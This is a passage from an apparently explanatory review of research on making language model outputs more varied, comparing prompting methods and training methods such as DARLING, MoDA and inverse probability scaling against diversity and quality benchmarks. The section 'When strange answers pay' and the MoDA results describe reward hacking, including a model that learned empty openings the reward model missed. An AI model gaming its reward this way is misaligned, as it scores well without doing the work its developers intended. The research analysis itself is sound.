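| Llama 3.1 8B | User's message | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | User's message | 11.0% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | System prompt | 8.9% | 9.1% |
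| GPT-4o | System prompt | 7.3% | 7.3% |

The original version of verbalized sampling puts its request in the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. Asking for probabilities there made almost no difference, but asking for them in the user's message lowered the score for both models. The test covers only two older models and has no error bars, so it is better evidence against a large benefit than for harm.

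Geng and colleagues compared plain lists with verbalized sampling on newer models and found that the result depended on the length of the answers. For chat prompts, plain lists gave more variety on all four models they report in detail. With Claude Opus 4.8, the Vendi score over answers of acceptable quality was 7.9 for plain lists and 4.1 for verbalized sampling. For stories, verbalized sampling gave more variety on all four models, with scores of 6.9 against 5.7 on Opus.

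However, the story prompts differed in their length instructions as well as in whether they asked for probabilities. The verbalized sampling prompt asked for about 400 words per story, because the models wrote one-sentence snippets without a target. The plain list prompt had no target, and only 19% of its stories from Opus met the quality threshold, compared with 47% for verbalized sampling. The length instruction could explain much of that difference.

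Verbalized sampling beats direct prompting, which scored only 1.8 on the chat prompts with Opus, but most of the gain probably comes from asking for a list. Geng and colleagues suspect that plain lists did worse in earlier work because researchers hadn't tuned list length and had drawn far fewer answers per prompt.

### Longer lists, weaker answers

Liu and colleagues also compared asking a model for one answer, two answers or all possible answers per call. They collected 50 answers for each prompt from real conversations. The table gives the results for a model picked at random from a pool of 18 open models.

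| Answers requested per call | Different answers in 50 | Average quality (maximum 10) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| All | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Asking for all the answers at once doubled the number of different answers but lowered their average quality by about a quarter. Answers later in the list tended to be worse, and their quality varied more. Answers also got shorter. On the hand-picked NoveltyBench prompts, their average length fell from 49 to 17 when the prompt asked for all answers instead of one.

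Coverage makes this trade look attractive because it adds up quality over all the different answers, so 40 answers worth 3 points each score the same as 24 worth 5. A company that needs varied test data might want the 40, but someone choosing a title for a memoir would probably rather read the 24. Liu and colleagues suggest asking for one answer when the quality of each answer matters more.

The best list length depends on what the list contains. Geng and colleagues tried lists of 8 to 256 answers and settled on 32 for chat and 8 for stories, because a model can't keep track of many stories of several hundred words each.

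### A different prompt for each draw

Users can ask for one answer at a time and change the prompt between calls, instead of asking for longer lists. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request reliably raised the embedding diversity of the metaphors in their study. Both the average distance between answers and the number of independent directions over which they spread increased, within single models and in the pooled answers.

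This is evidence that prompts can change what models write, but not that the answers contain new ideas, because embeddings are a poor measure of new ideas. A prompt that asked for unusual language could raise the score even if nearly every answer still used the river.

*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this gap. In its method, one model reads the user's prompt and writes a short piece of advice, called a primer. A second model then receives both the prompt and the primer. When asked what a time traveller would notice first in a new era, the second model would normally describe the sky or the city. When given a primer to focus on an object that shouldn't exist in that era, it described an obsidian tablet with strands of pulsing metal in its cracks.

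Qwen3-8B, a small open model, generated 64 answers to each of 100 NoveltyBench prompts. The primers came from the same model, either as released or after further training.

| Prompt | Embedding diversity (×100) | Different answers in 64 | Quality (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 12.3 | 18.1 | 90.5 |
| With an untrained model's primer | 20.6 | 20.0 | 91.7 |
| With a trained model's primer | 33.4 | 45.3 | 85.7 |

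The untrained primers raised embedding diversity by two thirds, but the number of different answers rose by only two, which is within the margin of error. The trained primers raised both measures considerably but lowered quality by about five points. Training rewarded primers when the resulting answers were good and differed from each other and from what the second model usually wrote. It did not change the second model, so the primer model can also be used with commercial systems.

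With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the trained primers increased the number of different answers out of 64 from 2.8 to 28.5 and raised the quality score from 90.2 to 94.3. Across four commercial models, Albalak and colleagues report 4.5 to 10 times as many different answers and slightly higher quality. The primers probably lowered quality somewhat, though. The judge's scoring criteria included surprise, so the quality score partly measured the novelty that the primers were meant to produce. Many of the additional answers were also weak or close to the model's usual ones. After Albalak and colleagues removed such answers, the commercial models had an average of 10 to 22 different answers left per prompt.

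Each primed answer also takes two calls instead of one. And a primer can't supply knowledge or skill that the second model lacks.

Personas add variation with less compute. Geng and colleagues told the model in each call to answer as a particular person, drawn at random from a large set of fictional Americans. The model was to let the persona influence only the choices that the request left open, and not to mention it in the answer. With Opus 4.8, this raised diversity in chat from 1.8 to 5.5. The share of valid answers fell only from 95% to 94%, but with the open model Inkling it fell from 98% to 85%. A persona may also have no bearing on the task. A retired nurse and a truck driver might tell different stories about a bear, but they have no obvious reason to choose different passwords.

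### Choosing ideas with dice

Language models are bad at choosing randomly, but ordinary software can do it easily. Gacha Decoding, from the paper by Geng and colleagues, therefore has the model list the options and a random number generator choose among them.

The method first has the model list the decisions that will shape the answer. For a story about a dog, these might be the setting, the dog's role and the narrator. The model then lists at least 32 options for the first decision, such as modern suburbia and historical Japan, and the software picks one uniformly at random. The model sees that choice before it lists options for the next decision. After four decisions, the model proposes eight overall approaches, and the software picks one. In a final call, the model writes the story from the chosen plan.

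For chat prompts, each of four decisions has 24 options and there are eight overall approaches, which gives 24⁴ × 8, or about 2.7 million, possible plans. Many would lead to similar answers. But because the options depend on earlier choices, they can include unusual ones that a single list probably wouldn't. For example, if a story is set in ancient Rome, later options might include a plot about gladiators or a conspiracy in the senate.

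The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.8, with 256 answers per prompt. Diversity is the Vendi score over answers whose quality is at least 95% of the average for direct prompting. For stories, it is an average over eight features, including genre, setting and narrator, so the chat and story columns aren't comparable.

| Method | Chat diversity | Valid chat answers | Story diversity | Story quality (maximum 20) |
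|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gacha Decoding | 13.1 | 80% | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Plain list | 7.9 | 89% | 5.7 | 11.8 |
| Verbalized sampling | 4.1 | 95% | 6.9 | 14.1 |
| Personas | 5.5 | 94% | 8.4 | 15.7 |
| Random string in the prompt | 2.9 | 98% | 6.1 | 16.5 |
| Direct prompting | 1.8 | 95% | 5.5 | 15.2 |

Gacha Decoding had the highest diversity in both columns. With this method, the model wrote several second-person stories when asked for a horror story set in a Singapore apartment, which it never did in 256 attempts with any other method. The stories also received higher quality scores than those from direct prompting, perhaps because planning helps. The model was told which eight features the diversity score would measure under every method, but Gacha Decoding could make especially good use of that information by turning the features into decisions.

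In chat, one in five of the method's answers was invalid, compared with one in twenty for direct prompting. With GPT-OSS 120B, the share of valid answers fell from 92% to 64%. The diversity score excludes invalid answers, but a user who asks once may still get one. A randomly chosen option can conflict with part of the user's request, so a system built on this method would need to check its answers before showing them.

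Geng and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them. When Opus chose from its own lists instead of using the random number generator, chat diversity fell from 10.6 to 5.3 in a test with 128 answers. The model tended to pick options near the middle of the list. Making the decisions independently gave a diversity of 8.0, and listing complete plans in one step gave 7.6. With greedy decoding, the full method lost only about 5% of its chat diversity on GPT-OSS 120B, because most of its randomness comes from outside the model.

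Stronger models also benefited more from Gacha Decoding. Among five Qwen 3.5 models, those better at following instructions generally gave less varied chat answers with direct prompting but more varied ones with Gacha Decoding. This suggests that a model can concentrate its probability on fewer answers and still become better at listing alternatives when asked.

The paper's efficiency figures are less impressive if you count model calls. About 55 Gacha answers were as diverse as 256 answers from plain lists. But with four decisions, each Gacha answer takes seven calls: one to plan the decisions, four to list options, one to propose approaches and one to write. The 55 answers therefore take 385 calls, while lists of 32 produce 256 answers in eight calls. The difference in computation is smaller than the difference in calls, because most of the extra calls have short outputs and the list calls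 have long ones. Still, a plain list is a sensible first choice for short answers.

### Using several models

If different models repeat different answers, pooling them should increase variety. Liu and colleagues tested this with 18 open models from four families, asking each to list all the answers it could. No model was best for every prompt. OLMo 2 1B, the smallest model in its family, did best on average, with 23.8% coverage. Perfectly choosing the best model for each prompt would have raised coverage to 33.0%.

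A router tries to predict that choice before any model answers. The best version had one small classifier per model, which used the model's internal representation of the prompt to estimate whether that model would give the best set of answers. Trained on 700 prompts from real conversations, the router reached 26.3% on new prompts from the same source, about a quarter of the possible gain. On the hand-picked NoveltyBench prompts, its advantage over the best single model was not statistically significant, though a version that used a general-purpose representation of the prompt did slightly better.

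The router gave fewer different answers than OLMo 2 1B alone (38.1 in 50, compared with 42.6), but their average quality was higher (3.6, compared with 3.0). It also took two to three times as long, mostly because it often chose larger models. A router has to match the prompt it will be used with, because models that gave the best sets when asked for complete lists were often poor choices for drawing one answer at a time.

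Combining answers from more models helped only a little. In a small test on ten prompts, coverage rose from 20.9% with one randomly chosen model to 24.3% with ten, for the same total of 50 answers. When the models with the best average performance were used first, adding more did not consistently help, and using all 18 lowered coverage from 27.1% to 22.5%. One would expect this if the models' answers overlap and the weaker models add more poor answers than new ideas.

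Larger commercial models also had low coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reached about 21%, less than OLMo 2 1B. Their answers were much better on average, though, so users who want a few good options may still be better off with them.

The simplest way to combine an aligned model with a base model is to take half the answers from each. The base model would supply variety that the aligned model lacks. But the judge of Olmo 3's stories nearly always preferred the finished models to the base model, so half of the readers would get a story that was probably much worse.

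The base model could instead write only the opening, and the aligned model could write the rest. The two-token oracle of Banayeeanzade and colleagues showed that an opening can have a large effect, but a base model would also produce the bad openings that their oracle excluded. An aligned model might also continue an unusual opening with a familiar story.

### Can prompts make up for training?

Two studies conclude that changing how people use a finished model isn't enough to solve the problem. *Artificial Hivemind* argues that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Schaeffer and colleagues object that the paper bases this conclusion on min-p alone and offers no evidence that a change in training would work better. Karouzos and colleagues argue from their results on Olmo 3 that changes at inference time, when the model is in use, cannot address the loss of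 diversity on their own.

Claude Opus 4.8 became about seven times as diverse in chat with Gacha Decoding as with direct prompting, without any change to its weights. So a model that keeps repeating itself may still be able to produce many other good answers. Olmo 3's 7B models might have lost more of these answers than Opus has, and giving them the same prompts could test that. Karouzos and colleagues tested removing written reasoning, but they didn't ask the models for lists, use personas or choose plans at random.

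However, a large gain over direct prompting may still fall short of full recovery. The Opus comparison doesn't include a base model, so we don't know how much diversity is still missing. *Verbalized Sampling* compares its results with a base model and reports only partial recovery.

Prompts also leave the default unchanged, so people who type "Tell me a joke about coffee" will still get the usual joke. A provider could help by having the model write a hidden list and showing each user one joke from it at random. Even if the list always contained the same five jokes, two users would get the same one only 20% of the time. The provider would have to generate five jokes to deliver one, and on average that joke would probably be a little worse than the model's usual one.

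## Can diversity be made part of the training objective?

Developers can change a model's default answer by training it for variety as well as quality. They can choose different training pairs, alter the reward or the KL penalty, change the update rule, or train towards a measured distribution of human answers. But bad answers are usually more varied than good ones, so a method has to avoid rewarding answers that are merely strange.

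### Pairs that favour a rare answer

Direct preference optimization learns from a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. When a reward model supplies the judgments, developers often choose the highest-scoring of several responses and reject the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the training step but select the pair differently:

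1. Sample N responses to the prompt and score each with a reward model.
2. Put the responses whose scores are close to the highest in a good set, and those close to the lowest in a bad set. A setting ρ determines how close, as a percentage of the range of scores.
3. Choose the most unusual response in the good set and reject the most common one in the bad set.

The loss is the usual one:

loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)) − β ln(π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)))

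Here y_c is the chosen response, y_r is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lowering the loss makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. With ρ = 0, the method is ordinary DPO.

Suppose the scores for a set of coffee jokes range from 2 to 8, and ρ is 25%. The good set then contains every joke scoring at least 6.5. Ordinary DPO would choose the usual joke that scores 8, but this method would choose a rare joke that scores 7. A response can count as rare because the model gives it a low probability, because it contains uncommon words, or because another language model picked it as the most different.

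In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B generated a random person with a first name, city of birth and occupation. The original model named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. Every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward, so the good and bad sets were identical, and the method preferred rare valid answers to common ones. Lanchantin and colleagues report up to 45.6% more diversity than with ordinary DPO, and a higher average score from a separate reward model. But they trained and tested on a single prompt. They also measured diversity as the number of different names, cities and occupations divided by the number of valid answers, so a made-up city would count as a new one. In a second task, where the model wrote five keywords for a story with a given title, they report a 74.6% gain in diversity with similar win rates.

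Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, leave the pairs alone and change how much each one counts. They multiply the DPO loss by

w = λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

where the four scores describe the preferred response and the λs are adjustable weights. Diversity is its average distance from the other preferred responses to the prompt. Surprise is how improbable a reference model finds it, and a reward model supplies the quality score. Novelty compares how far apart the meanings of its words are with the figure for the other responses. The formula takes the absolute difference, so unusually monotonous text also counts as novel.

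The weight never reverses a preference, so if raters preferred a common answer to a rare one, training still favours the common answer, only less strongly. This is a useful safeguard because a nonsensical response gets credit for surprise only if people preferred it to another. The pairs come from a collection of more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 creativity tests, each rated by at least two people. Ismayilzada and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 42,058 English pairs. They report that the trained models gave more novel, diverse and surprising answers than GPT-4o or the same models trained with ordinary DPO, while quality stayed high. Unlike most of the other studies, they used human ratings as well as automatic scores. However, the test metrics included novelty, diversity and surprise, which the models had been trained on, so they should be expected to do well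 on them.

### Multiplying quality by difference

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, so developers can reward variety directly. DARLING, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, samples eight answers per prompt and uses a classifier to group those that say the same thing. The reward for answer i is

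reward_i = quality_i × (share of the other answers that differ from answer i)

In their example, two of four programming jokes rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of these differs from two of the other three answers, so it gets a factor of 2/3, while the other two jokes get a factor of 1. The paper's formula defines the factor the other way round, apparently by mistake. The training algorithm, a version of GRPO, then makes answers more likely if their reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

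Suppose a group contains eight river metaphors of quality 8, plus one thief metaphor and one weaver metaphor, each of quality 6. Each river metaphor differs from only two of the other nine responses, so it earns 8 × 2/9, or about 1.8. The thief and weaver metaphors differ from all nine, so they earn the full 6 each. The river metaphors fall below the group average of 2.6, so training makes them less likely, even though they are the better answers.

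As the rivers become rarer, their reward rises. In a large group, an idea of quality q that makes up a share p of the answers receives a reward of about q(1 − p). Without a KL penalty, the shares settle when all three ideas receive the same reward, here at 45% rivers, 27% thieves and 27% weavers. Rivers, the better metaphor, are still the most common but no longer displace the other two.

Li and colleagues trained Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The table compares DARLING with ordinary GRPO by the number of different answers in ten on NoveltyBench and by the win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o judged the answers.

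| Model | Training | Different answers in ten | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DARLING mostly kept the 8B model's answers from becoming less varied during training, and it made the 70B model's answers more varied than before. Quality rose more than with GRPO in both cases, which suggests that trying more kinds of answer during training also helped the models find better ones. But the classifier used in training learned from the same human labels as NoveltyBench's own classifier, so the benchmark isn't an independent check on diversity.

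In one published example, DARLING also had the side effect of adding explanation the user didn't want. The user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets and added, "I don't need to hear your whole thought process." The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time with a long explanation. The cause could be the quality reward rather than the diversity reward, since reward models often give longer answers higher scores.

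### When strange answers pay

A reward for difference alone would be easy to exploit. There are many more bad answers to a prompt than good ones, and the bad ones can be very different from each other. A model could raise its diversity score by switching languages, changing the subject or adding irrelevant text. This is called reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without doing what its developers wanted.

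Adding quality and diversity scores together doesn't reliably prevent nonsense from outscoring a better response. Suppose an ordinary joke has a quality of 8 and a distance of 0.1 from its neighbours, while a string of nonsense has a quality of 1 and a distance of 0.5. If distance has a weight of 10, the joke scores 9 and the nonsense scores 6. If the weight is 100, the joke scores 18 and the nonsense scores 51.

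Multiplying quality by diversity is safer because an answer of zero quality gets no reward, however unusual it is, but weak answers can still be rewarded. Suppose a prompt has one good idea of quality 8 and a great many different weak ones of quality 3. Training settles when the good idea makes up 5/8 of the answers, because its reward, 8 × (1 − 5/8) = 3, then matches that of the weak ones. The remaining 3/8 of the answers are weak. A KL penalty would reduce that share if the reference model rarely gave the weak answers.

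MoDA, a method from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), therefore pays for diversity only above a quality bar. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, under the system prompts "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The reward for each answer is

reward_i = λ_q × quality_i + λ_d × g_i × d_i + penalties

The gate g_i is 1 if the answer's score reaches the bar and 0 otherwise. To set the bar, the method scores five answers from the original model and takes

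bar = lowest score + α × (highest score − mean score)

If the five scores are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 and α is 0.5, the bar is 4.8, so an answer can clear it while scoring below the original model's average. The diversity term d_i is the embedding distance to the nearest of the other five answers. In a set of five rivers and one thief, each river's nearest neighbour is another river, so its diversity term is close to zero. An average distance would be higher for every river because it would include the distance to the thief. The penalties are negative amounts for excessive length, answering in the wrong language, and formatting faults such as mentioning the role.

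The paper also reports results without the gate. With only a diversity reward, Qwen3-8B became the most diverse variant, but its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was the lowest, and its accuracy collapsed when it answered under a role. An added diversity reward with a weight of 1 increased diversity modestly, while weights of 10 and 100 increased it greatly but lowered accuracy under the roles. Removing the penalty for mixing languages also reduced quality in some cases.

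### Forty shades of blue and one night too many

In the test that gave the MoDA paper its title, Qwen3-8B named a shade of blue 100 times, giving 18 different shades before training and 40 after. The trained model's average embedding diversity was 77% higher than that of the original model given the same role prompts, so the roles alone don't explain such gains.

The main results are less clear than the paper's claim that MoDA beats its rivals on both diversity and quality. On the open-ended prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*, embedding distance rose from 0.13 to 0.48. But the paper measures quality by accuracy on seven general benchmarks, such as school maths, which the model took without a role, so the scores don't show whether the varied answers were good. Average accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but more than 80% of that gain came from two of the benchmarks, on which the original model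 had scored only 22% and 48%.

NoveltyBench does score the varied answers themselves, and quality there rose from 4.58 to 5.47 when Qwen3-8B answered directly. When the model reasoned first, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39 while the embedding distance rose from 0.26 to 0.80. On the *Artificial Hivemind* prompts, the distance with reasoning reached 0.91, which presumably means an average similarity of 0.09. Jiang and colleagues found similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to different prompts. They used a different embedding model, so the comparison is loose, but answers this dissimilar may no longer address the same question.

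With another model, GLM-4-9B, quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to 2.70, partly because the model had learned to open with empty phrases such as "As a model...", which the reward model did not penalize. Removing these openings raised the score to 3.30, still well below the original.

A published example shows how a distance score can miss repetition. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original Qwen3-8B gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. After MoDA, the six roles gave *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and *The Great Gatsby*. All six books are real, but four titles contain "night", and some are doubtful choices for a list of top books.

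With MoDA, unlike the other reward methods, leaving out the role is meant to restore the model's standard behaviour. That suits a question such as when Einstein's birthday is, but someone who simply asks for a joke also gets the default. A provider who wanted different users to get different jokes could add a random role number to each request.

### Splitting the KL penalty

The KL penalty does two jobs that developers may want to control separately. It can be written as

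KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y) − H(π)

where H(π) is the entropy. The first term, the cross-entropy, penalizes answers that the reference model finds unlikely, and the second rewards variety. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each its own strength. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] + α × H(π) + β × Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y)

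and the best possible distribution is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

When α = β, this is the ordinary optimum. The table shows it for the five coffee jokes, with β = 0.1 and half a point of extra reward for the first joke.

| α | First joke | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary KL penalty) | 99% | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 84% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 31% | 4.8 |

At α = 1, the exponent β/α flattens the reference probabilities, so the jokes are more evenly spread than in the reference model, whose effective number was 4.3. Slocum and colleagues compare α to a temperature that acts on whole answers instead of single tokens. Like a high temperature, a high α also makes unlikely nonsense more probable, which the reward then has to counteract.

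Setting α = 1 can also make a model's answers match how people divide on a question. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Under the standard model of preferences, A's reward is then higher than B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the reference model assigns the two answers equal probability, a model with α = 1 gives A 70% of the time. With α = 0.1, the odds in favor of A are (7/3)¹⁰, so A appears more than 99.9% of the time.

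Proportional answers make sense if the 30% hold a different view, but not if they misread the question. Slocum and colleagues point out that in the second case, a lower α works like a majority vote that filters out errors. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data they used, but it isn't possible to tell from that rate alone how much of the disagreement was error. Their method performed best with α between the ordinary value and 1.

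### Dividing the reward by the probability

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes changing the update itself. In a simple model where training adjusts one raw score z_i per outcome, maximizing the average reward changes that score at the rate

dz_i/dt = p_i × (r_i − mean reward)

The factor p_i favors common answers. Suppose a model answers "1" with probability 0.6, "2" with probability 0.3, and something invalid otherwise. Both valid answers receive a reward of 1 and invalid ones receive 0, so the mean reward is 0.9. The score of "1" rises at a rate of 0.06 and that of "2" at 0.03, so the more common answer's lead grows although both are equally good. The paper calls the resulting collapse inevitable even for equal rewards. Under its formula, however, collapse also requires some answers with lower rewards. If every answer received 1, no score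 would change, and any drift would have to come from random sampling.

The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's current probability. Taken literally, this would achieve nothing:

Σ p_i × (r_i/p_i) = Σ r_i

The sum on the right is the same for every model, so there is nothing to maximize. The method therefore treats the denominator as a fixed number during each update. It copies the current probability, divides by the copy, and lets only the p_i in front respond to training. The result is

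dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i × Σ r_k

In the example, "1" now moves at 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2 and "2" at 1 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.4, so the rarer answer catches up. The probabilities stop changing when p_i = r_i/Σ r_k, so each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. This is mathematically the same as supervised fine-tuning on examples in which every outcome appears in proportion to its reward.

Making probabilities proportional to reward works well when wrong answers get exactly zero, but it could be a problem with graded rewards. If five good jokes scored about 7 points each and 1,000 bad ones scored 1 point each, the good jokes would together get only about 3% of the probability.

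In practice, the program samples a group of answers, counts how often each outcome appears, and divides each answer's reward by its outcome's share of the group. A minimum share keeps the result from becoming too large. This method works only if the program can recognize when two answers are the same. In a group of 16 stories, no two would match word for word, so every reward would be multiplied by 16 and their relative sizes would stay the same unless a classifier first grouped the stories by idea.

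The paper used Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with several correct solutions, all of which a program can list, and measured the share that the model found.

| Task | Ordinary GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some observations | 16% | 44% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit some observations | 10% | 61% |

These gains are large, and they are more reliable than a judge's scores because they were measured with exact checks. But their size depends on tuning. On the causal graphs, the share ranged from 18% to 44% across different group sizes and minimum values, and the headline result used the best setting. Every setting did better than ordinary GRPO.

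### Putting the base model's layers back

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the one below. A base model and the aligned model made from it have the same layers with different weights, so developers can swap some of them. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, replace one continuous block of an aligned model's layers with those of the base model:

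layer k = base layer if i ≤ k ≤ j, aligned layer otherwise

This takes no training and no extra computation when the model is used, but it requires the weights of both models, which the public doesn't have for commercial systems.

To choose i and j, they use 40 simple prompts such as a request for a random integer from 0 to 5. For every possible block, a program computes the total probability of valid answers and the entropy among them. It then selects the block with the highest entropy that keeps at least 90% of the aligned model's validity. The search takes an hour or less on one A100 chip. For Llama 3.1 8B, it selected layers 12 to 17, counting from 0.

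In tests on poems, stories and jokes with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, embedding diversity rose by 42.5% on average, while quality scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 2.1%. Averaging the weights of the base and aligned models raised diversity by only 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US national park, the number of different correct answers rose by 169.5%, while the share of answers that were correct fell by 1.8%. The gains persisted at a higher temperature and with verbalized sampling.

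It is surprising that digits would reveal which layers to restore for poetry, and the evidence for it has a flaw. As a control, the study restored the same number of layers at the end of the stack, which substantially lowered the share of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B. But that model has 28 layers, and the block selected for it, layers 12 to 27, is already at the end of the stack. The control should therefore have been identical to the model it was compared with, so at least one of the published settings is probably wrong.

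### Models that are too diverse

More diversity is an improvement only up to some point, and none of these methods says where that point is. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* takes the variety of human answers as the target. It uses the collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt match:

C(p) = Σ p(y)²

For the five coffee jokes, the collision probability is 0.27, the chance given earlier that two strangers get the same joke. The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by that of people. If R is above 1, the model repeats itself more than people do, and if it is below 1, the model is too diverse.

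The paper tested four aligned models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer to a survey question. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while Qwen3.5-2B was already close to 1. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning on about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on less data could move the ratio further from 1. Early in fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before returning close to 1.

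On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Programs from both Gemma models were less varied than people's, and those from both Qwen models were more varied. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved the median ratio closer to 1, whether it started above or below 1. But the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of the excess variety may have been mistakes.

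The paper also proves that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

If the divergence is 0.01, the collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1, which is an informative bound for a survey question with five options. Collision probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 1, which can easily happen for a story of several hundred words.

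A ratio of 1 doesn't mean that a model's answers are right, either. If 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, a model that outputs "no" 70% of the time also has a ratio of 1. Fine-tuning on human answers discourages this, because it fits the answers and not just their spread. The method suits simulated surveys, where the goal is to reproduce people's actual answers, better than it suits jokes, because a model that perfectly matched a group of people would produce weak jokes as often as they do.

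### Comparing the results

The gains in this table use different metrics and baselines, so the percentages don't rank the methods.

| Method | Models and task | Change in diversity | Change in quality | Judge of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse Preference Optimization | Llama 3.1 8B, random people | Up to 45.6% above ordinary DPO | Higher | Reward model |
| Creative Preference Optimization | Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, creativity tests | Above ordinary DPO | Stays high | Automatic scores and people |
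| DARLING | Llama 70B, chat | 2.95 to 4.26 different answers in ten | Win rate 45% to 80% | GPT-4o |
| MoDA, direct answers | Qwen3-8B, NoveltyBench | Embedding distance 0.22 to 0.47 | 4.58 to 5.47 | Automatic score |
| MoDA, with reasoning | Qwen3-8B, NoveltyBench | Embedding distance 0.26 to 0.80 | 4.90 to 3.39 | Automatic score |
| Soft Preference Learning | Models trained on chat preferences | Rises with α | Best at a middle α | Not compared here |
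| Inverse probability scaling | Gemma 3 4B, causal graphs | 16% to 44% of solutions found | Only correct solutions count | Exact check |
| Layer restoration | Three 7–9B models, creative writing | 42.5% higher | 2.1% lower | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Fine-tuning on human answers | Four 2–4B models, surveys | Ratio within 10% of the human level | Aims to match people, not to improve | Human survey answers |

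For open-ended writing, the quality results for Diverse Preference Optimization, DARLING, MoDA and layer restoration come from automatic judges. If a judge favors the same kinds of text as the reward model used in training, its scores will overstate the gain in quality. Only DARLING has results here for a model above 9 billion parameters, and its 70B model dates from 2024. It is unknown whether any of these methods would make a current frontier model more varied without making it worse.

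The ranking of the methods also differs between studies. In the DARLING study, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 5.49 different answers in ten after DARLING and 4.34 after Diverse Preference Optimization. *Forty Shades of Blue* trained Qwen3-8B with both methods and found that Diverse Preference Optimization gave more varied answers to the *Artificial Hivemind* prompts, with an embedding distance of 0.27 against about 0.20, and better accuracy on the general benchmarks. DARLING's effect on the model's proposals for new scientific papers depended on which of two sets of training data was used. With DARLING's original data, variety and quality stayed close to their starting values. With the other set, variety rose from 0.16 to 0.54, but quality fell from 4.25 to 2.33.

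## Does diversity help when there is a right answer?

A maths problem usually has one correct answer, so a model that always finds it loses nothing by repeating itself. But most models are wrong some of the time, and when a user asks again after a wrong answer, the model can succeed only if it gives a different one.

### Right at least once

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

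pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark score is the average over its problems. Suppose model A solves every problem 60% of the time, while model B always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.84 | nearly 1 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

B is better for a single attempt, but A is better for two or more, as long as someone can tell which attempt is right.

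Researchers don't know p, so they draw n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. With 3 correct attempts in 10, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. Putting p = 0.3 into the first formula would give 0.51, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

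Majority voting takes the most frequent final answer among the k attempts, so it needs no answer key. With 16 attempts from model A, the vote is right about 79% of the time even if all the wrong attempts agree, and it is almost always right if they are scattered. But if the right answer has a probability of 20% and one wrong answer has 50%, the vote will usually pick the wrong one, even though pass@16 is 97%.

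### The base model catches up

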